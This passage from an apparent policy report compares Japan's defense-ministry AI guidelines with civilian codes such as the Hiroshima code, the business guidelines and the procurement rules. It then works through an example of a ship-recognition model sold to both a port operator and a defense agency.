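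In the guideline's most concrete link to the defense guidelines, the headquarters says it wants Japan's other guidelines on AI research and use to be consistent with the intent of its own, and expects revisions where appropriate. On a plain reading, this includes the defense guidelines, which the ministry issued six months earlier. They would probably need little rewriting, since Requirement B already covers fairness, transparency and safety. The Act's drafters had also expected fields with particular risks to need their own detailed rules, and gave guidance on generative AI in schools as an example. The defense guidelines fit that description, although the drafters did not mention them.

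### The position of J-AISI

The Ministry of Defense is also part of the structure that directs J-AISI. In a presentation dated 1 July, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) listed the ministry among the 12 ministries and agencies that take part in its work, along with five research and technology organizations. The National Security Secretariat also takes part, through the Cabinet Secretariat. Their representatives meet in a council, led by the Cabinet Office, that considers government policy on AI safety and receives J-AISI's plans and results. A separate steering committee under J-AISI's executive director assesses individual projects.

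Membership in the council does not put military AI under J-AISI's supervision. The Cabinet Office and the ministries give J-AISI its policies and directives, and it carries out studies on that basis, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The Ministry of Defense could presumably use the council to ask for help with evaluation, but it has no duty to submit a system to J-AISI, which is not a regulator.

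The institute's remit is broad enough to allow defense work, but little suggests it was designed for that. J-AISI defines AI safety as a state in which people have reduced AI's risks to society, including physical, psychological and economic ones. In the report that gives this definition, J-AISI noted that the United States had extended AI safety to national security, and presented this as a difference between countries. The working groups it named in July dealt with healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking that a product meets a standard).

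There is no public evidence that J-AISI has tested or advised on a military system. It reported nine projects on evaluation methods for fiscal 2025, none of which involved a military system. They included guides to safety evaluation and red teaming (testing a system by attacking it), a method for responding to AI incidents and a handbook on data quality. Confidential advice might not be made public, however, and J-AISI would be an obvious choice if the ministry's technical panel wanted outside experts.

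A defense supplier can use J-AISI's work without any such arrangement. In September 2025 the institute released a safety evaluation tool as open-source software, along with its test data, then brought together about ten companies to discuss improvements. The defense guidelines came out three months before this tool and so could not recommend it, but J-AISI's guides to evaluation and red teaming had been available since 2024.

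The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the English version of its catalogue, lists the defense guidelines under guidelines "of other government agencies", apart from the main list that includes the Article 13 guideline and the AI Guidelines for Business. The entry mostly covers general risks of AI, such as biased data, copyright infringement and effects on employment. It omits the two risk classes and the legal and policy review, so a supplier who relied on it would not learn that the ministry can cancel a project.

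J-AISI may move closer to security work. On 19 December 2025, a subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed a major expansion of the institute, with Britain's equivalent as the benchmark. It wanted AI developers around the world to commission J-AISI to evaluate their most advanced models before release. It also wanted the institute to become better able to assess cybersecurity as both attackers and defenders turn to AI. Cybersecurity is also a priority for the Ministry of Defense's own use of AI, so it is the area where the ministry and J-AISI are most likely to work together.

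## Which voluntary codes apply to a company that supplies the military

Neither of Japan's main voluntary AI codes exempts defense work. A company that follows them for civilian customers can keep following them when it sells to the military, but the codes do not replace the Ministry of Defense's own review. A European treaty and the Japanese government's rules for buying generative AI do contain defense exclusions.

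### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary guidance for developers of "the most advanced AI systems". These include generative AI and foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Public bodies can endorse the code as well as companies and universities, so a defense laboratory that trained such a model would be eligible. The G7 asks developers to take eleven actions:

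1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publicly report what a system can do, where it fails and what it suits.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with industry, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies on AI governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
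7. Develop ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks.
8. Give priority to research that reduces societal, safety and security risks.
9. Give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop and adopt international technical standards.
11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The G7's guiding principles for developers cover the same eleven points more briefly. In December 2023 the G7 extended them, where relevant, to everyone involved with advanced AI and added a twelfth on responsible use. *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from MIC and METI, reprints the extended principles and tells businesses involved in "all AI systems" to act on them. Read literally, that phrase covers even a simple image classifier, although the G7 wrote the principles for advanced systems.

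The G7 code does not mention military use. The nearest thing to a prohibition is a sentence against developing AI in ways that seriously harm individuals or communities, or that pose substantial risks to safety and human rights. An opponent of AI weapons could quote that sentence, but it also deals with terrorism and crime. The G7 also reminded states of their duties under human rights law without mentioning international humanitarian law, which would be a strange omission in a text about weapons. Japan endorsed the Political Declaration on military AI a month after the G7 issued the code, and evidently saw no conflict between the two.

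Several of the actions still matter to a defense supplier. Under the first, developers test whether a system could make it easier to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The G7 was concerned about the spread of such weapons, not a military's own use of AI, but a company that sells a large language model to the Ministry of Defense would still have reason to run the test. Developers also check for offensive cyber capabilities and the capacity to control physical systems. The G7 added that the cyber capabilities can have defensive uses and "might be appropriate to include in a system", which is as close as it came to accepting security applications.

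The G7 code is more demanding than the defense guidelines on testing and security. The G7 calls for both internal and independent external testing, whereas the ministry's own staff review its projects. The G7 also lists specific security measures, such as limiting access to model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and running a program to detect insider threats. The ministry's reviewers ask only whether the project has considered security measures.

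Public reporting is harder to reconcile with defense work. The G7 wants companies to publish a transparency report for every significant new release, including the results of safety evaluations and red teaming. A company could publish one for its general model and omit the version it adapted for the military. The G7 did not define "release", so it is unclear whether the code also calls for a report when a company delivers a model to a single government customer.

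The G7 promised in the code to work with the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, on ways to monitor whether developers follow it. In December 2024, the G7 agreed on the resulting reporting framework, under which organizations report how they follow the code and the OECD publishes their responses on its website. By March 2026, 25 organizations had submitted responses, including nine Japanese companies, according to MIC and METI. The responses are self-reported, so the ministry could use a supplier's response as background but would learn little from it about a particular piece of equipment.

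### The AI Guidelines for Business

The business guidelines from MIC and METI cover companies and public bodies, but not people who use AI outside business or those who only supply data. The guidelines make no exception for defense contractors or the Ministry of Defense, though MIC and METI note that a public institution may need a different approach from a private company when it provides or uses AI.

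A contractor that trains a model is a developer under the guidelines. If it builds the model into a product, it is also a provider. The ministries warn that a company may lose business if society finds its efforts inadequate. This commercial pressure to follow the guidelines is probably weaker in defense, where the public sees less of the product.

Version 1.2 defines physical AI as a system that senses its surroundings, works out how to reach objectives set by humans, and acts "without human intervention". This is an ordinary way to describe a warehouse robot, but the same description of a lethal weapon would raise questions under Requirement A-2, which rules out weapons that operate completely without human involvement. Physical AI differs from what A-2 rules out because a human still sets its objectives, but a supplier would be unwise to reuse a civilian product description in a defense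 proposal.

The guidelines contain ten common principles. Each organization should carry out seven of them itself: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency and accountability. Organizations should pursue the other three with the rest of society: education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation.

### What the Ministry of Defense took from the principles

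Japan's Ministry of Defense used the business guidelines as a reference for the 2024 Basic Policy. It said in the policy that applying all of their content to defense would be inappropriate, because the guidelines cover every kind of business and do not necessarily reflect developments in defense. It included edited versions of the parts it considered important.

The ministry kept nine of the ten principles and dropped fair competition. Under safety, it kept reliability, robustness and human control but left out the general instruction to avoid harming people's lives, bodies and property, which no military could accept as a rule for its weapons. It also adopted some of the advice to developers, such as preparing a system for unexpected environments, limiting the risk that a connected robot goes out of control, and keeping records that third parties can check as far as possible.

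Requirement B, which the ministry published a year later, is narrower again. The table compares it with the ten principles.

| Business principle | In the 2024 Basic Policy's list? | Nearest part of Requirement B | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-centricity | Yes | B-1, B-2 | Operator control and over-reliance remain; diversity, disinformation and sustainability drop out |
| Safety | Yes | B-5, B-6 | The military test concerns malfunction and reliability, not all harm to people |
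| Fairness | Yes | B-3 | Both cover bias; the business principle focuses on discrimination against people |
| Privacy protection | Yes | None by name | B-7 would cover it only through domestic law |
| Security | Yes | B-5 | One question in the military test |
| Transparency | Yes | B-4 | The ministry expects a clear account of data and algorithms |
| Accountability | Yes | B-1, B-4 | The military test also defines the operator's responsibility |
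| Education and literacy | Yes | B-2, in part | Only the operator's understanding of the system remains |
| Fair competition | No | None | Drops out |
| Innovation | Yes | None | Drops out |

Japan's civilian and defense AI guidelines both include safety, fairness and transparency, but a supplier cannot assume that the same evidence will satisfy both. The difference is clearest for transparency. MIC and METI do not necessarily expect a company to disclose its algorithms or source code, and they allow for trade secrets. Under B-4, Japan's Ministry of Defense wants an account of both data and algorithms. A company could therefore fully meet the civilian transparency principle and still have too little to show the ministry's technical panel.

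The lack of a separate privacy heading in the defense guidelines matters less than it seems, because the ministry names privacy among the risks of AI in the background chapter, and a system that broke the Act on the Protection of Personal Information would fail B-7. But MIC and METI go further than the law and ask businesses to respect people's legitimate expectations of privacy. A ship-recognition camera that also records the faces of dock workers might be lawful but still violate those expectations.

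Fair competition and innovation are goals for the whole market and don't help a reviewer judge whether one prototype is safe, so it makes sense that the test omits them.

The military test also has elements that the business principles lack. One is a review under international humanitarian law, which MIC and METI do not name among the laws they tell businesses to observe. B-5 covers the effect of AI on the equipment connected to it and calls for test data that simulate the conditions of military use. The largest addition is that the ministry can cancel a defense project, whereas under the business guidelines a company sets its own goals, judges its own risks and decides whether to go ahead. This difference is smaller for low-risk systems, because the project office assesses itself.

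The Defense AI Vision revised the Basic Policy, so the policy's reference to the business guidelines may have changed. The Defense Ministry still follows the guidelines' development. Its cyber division observed the February 2026 meeting of the panel that does most of the work of updating them, according to 総務省's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第29回）議事概要* (2026), and also observed the joint meeting in March. The same division runs the ministry's AI training courses, so it may be as interested in office systems as in equipment.

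### Texts that exclude defense

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes matters relating to national defense. It also lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Japan signed in February 2025. A signature does not by itself oblige a state to carry out a treaty, but the convention would not cover defense projects even if Japan ratified it.

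The Hiroshima code does not mention military work, so a company cannot use it to claim that such work is exempt, as it might under a treaty with a defense clause. The company can only argue that a particular action in the code does not suit the work.

The government's purchasing rules exclude some defense systems but not the Ministry of Defense as a whole. The current version is the Digital Agency's *The Guideline for Japanese Government’s Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026), which a council of officials approved on 12 June 2026. It entered into force on 1 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Japan*. Under the Japanese text, none of the guideline applies to government information systems that handle any of the following:

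- specially designated secrets, which a 2013 law protects
- important economic security information, which a 2024 law protects
- documents that the government's records rules class as secret
- sensitive information on matters such as national security or public order, or information that could become sensitive in this way

The last item could let the Ministry of Defense exempt many of its systems, because much of the information it handles could become sensitive. Still, the exemption depends on the information in a system, not on which ministry owns it, so a chatbot that helps defense officials draft routine public notices would probably fall under the guideline.

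The voluntary business principles gain some force when the ministry buys a chatbot for office work. Officials who buy or use generative AI have to act on the ten common principles, under a guideline that ministries must follow. The guideline does not address suppliers directly, but officials have to secure their compliance through tenders, contracts and supervision. A company's contract for the ministry's office software could therefore include the business principles, while the review of a weapon it supplies would not refer to them.

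The two sets of rules also classify risk differently. Under the procurement guideline, an assistant that sends email replies without a human check is high-risk even if only one ministry uses it. If the defense guidelines covered the same assistant, they would class it as low-risk because no destructive function depends on it. The officer in charge of AI at each ministry reports likely high-risk projects to an advisory board in which J-AISI takes part. Through that board, J-AISI may be able to advise on the Ministry of Defense's office AI, but it has no similar channel for weapons.

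The guideline's detailed rules cover generative AI that takes in text or speech. Only its general arrangements for oversight and incident reporting apply to AI agents and to systems that take in images. The guideline doesn't cover other AI, such as a model that only classifies ships, but the government advises ministries to consult the business guidelines for such systems.

### Japan's position at the United Nations

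Japan's April 2025 working paper on military AI gives mixed evidence on whether the government sees civilian and military AI as separate subjects. In it, Japan told the United Nations that it has become extremely difficult in practice to distinguish civilian technology from security technology. It cited seven of the business principles, from human-centricity to accountability, as a reference for reducing military risks. But it also warned that treating particular AI technologies as a problem in military debates could hold back civilian innovation.

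But Japan's reply to the UN did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had promoted for almost two years. For international rules on military AI, it cited the Political Declaration, a series of summits on responsible military AI, and the talks on LAWS. Japan may have left out the Hiroshima process because the UN had asked specifically about military AI. Still, an obvious place to mention it was the passage saying that states must prevent AI from helping governments or other groups spread weapons of mass destruction, since the Hiroshima code has developers test for much the same danger.

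Japan therefore seems to treat the technology and basic principles as shared and the negotiations as separate. For a supplier, this means a change in the Hiroshima code would not automatically change what the Ministry of Defense requires, or vice versa.

### One model, two customers

Suppose a Japanese firm trains a model to recognize types of ship in camera images. It sells the model to a port operator for managing berths, and then to ATLA for a prototype coastal surveillance system. The table shows how the rules would probably apply.

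| Rule | Sale to the port operator | Sale to ATLA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Guidelines for Business | Apply; voluntary | Apply; voluntary |
| Hiroshima code of conduct | Only if the model counts as an advanced AI system | Same |
| Article 13 guideline | Applies; not binding | Applies; not binding |
| AI Promotion Act, Article 7 | The firm must cooperate with state AI measures; no penalty | Same |
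| Defense guidelines | Do not apply | Apply to a prototype; uncertain for finished software |
| Procurement guideline for generative AI | Does not apply | Does not apply to a model that only classifies images |

Nearly the same rules apply to the firm in both sales. It is a developer in both, and also a provider wherever it builds the model into a working product. If it has publicly said it follows the business guidelines, it has no basis in their text for dropping them when it sells to ATLA.

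The Hiroshima code probably does not cover the model, because a ship classifier is not among the most advanced AI systems. This is less certain if the firm built the classifier on another company's foundation model. The code would then apply mainly to that company, and the looser principles for all AI actors would apply to the firm.

The risk classification of the system sold to ATLA depends on its use. It could be low-risk if the model only labels ships on a screen for coastal observers, but not if the labels feed a weapon's targeting. The firm may not know how the system will be used when it signs the contract, and the use may change later. The business guidelines are useful here because they advise developers to set a clear policy on safe use so that unexpected uses do not cause harm. The firm could state in its contract whether it tested the model for targeting, and require notice before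 anyone connects it to a weapon.

The test results from the port will not be enough for the navy, because a hostile vessel may paint over its markings or copy the outline of a fishing boat, which merchant ships in a port have no reason to do. The firm would need new data for B-5, some of it from the Self-Defense Forces. Once ATLA retrains the model on secret images, the firm may be unable to use those improvements for the port, or even to learn how the military version performs. MIC and METI expect users to tell providers about changes in operating conditions, but do not explain how this should work when the conditions are secret.

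Disclosure is the most difficult problem because the two customers have opposite interests. Under the business guidelines, the firm should tell the port operator about the model's limitations, for example that it often mistakes small tankers for cargo ships in fog. If the military version has the same weakness, that notice would also help a hostile crew avoid recognition. MIC and METI ask for information only to a reasonable extent, so the firm could give the port a general warning and keep the detailed error rates confidential. Developing the two versions separately from an early stage would be safer, but the firm would lose much of the saving from selling one model twice.
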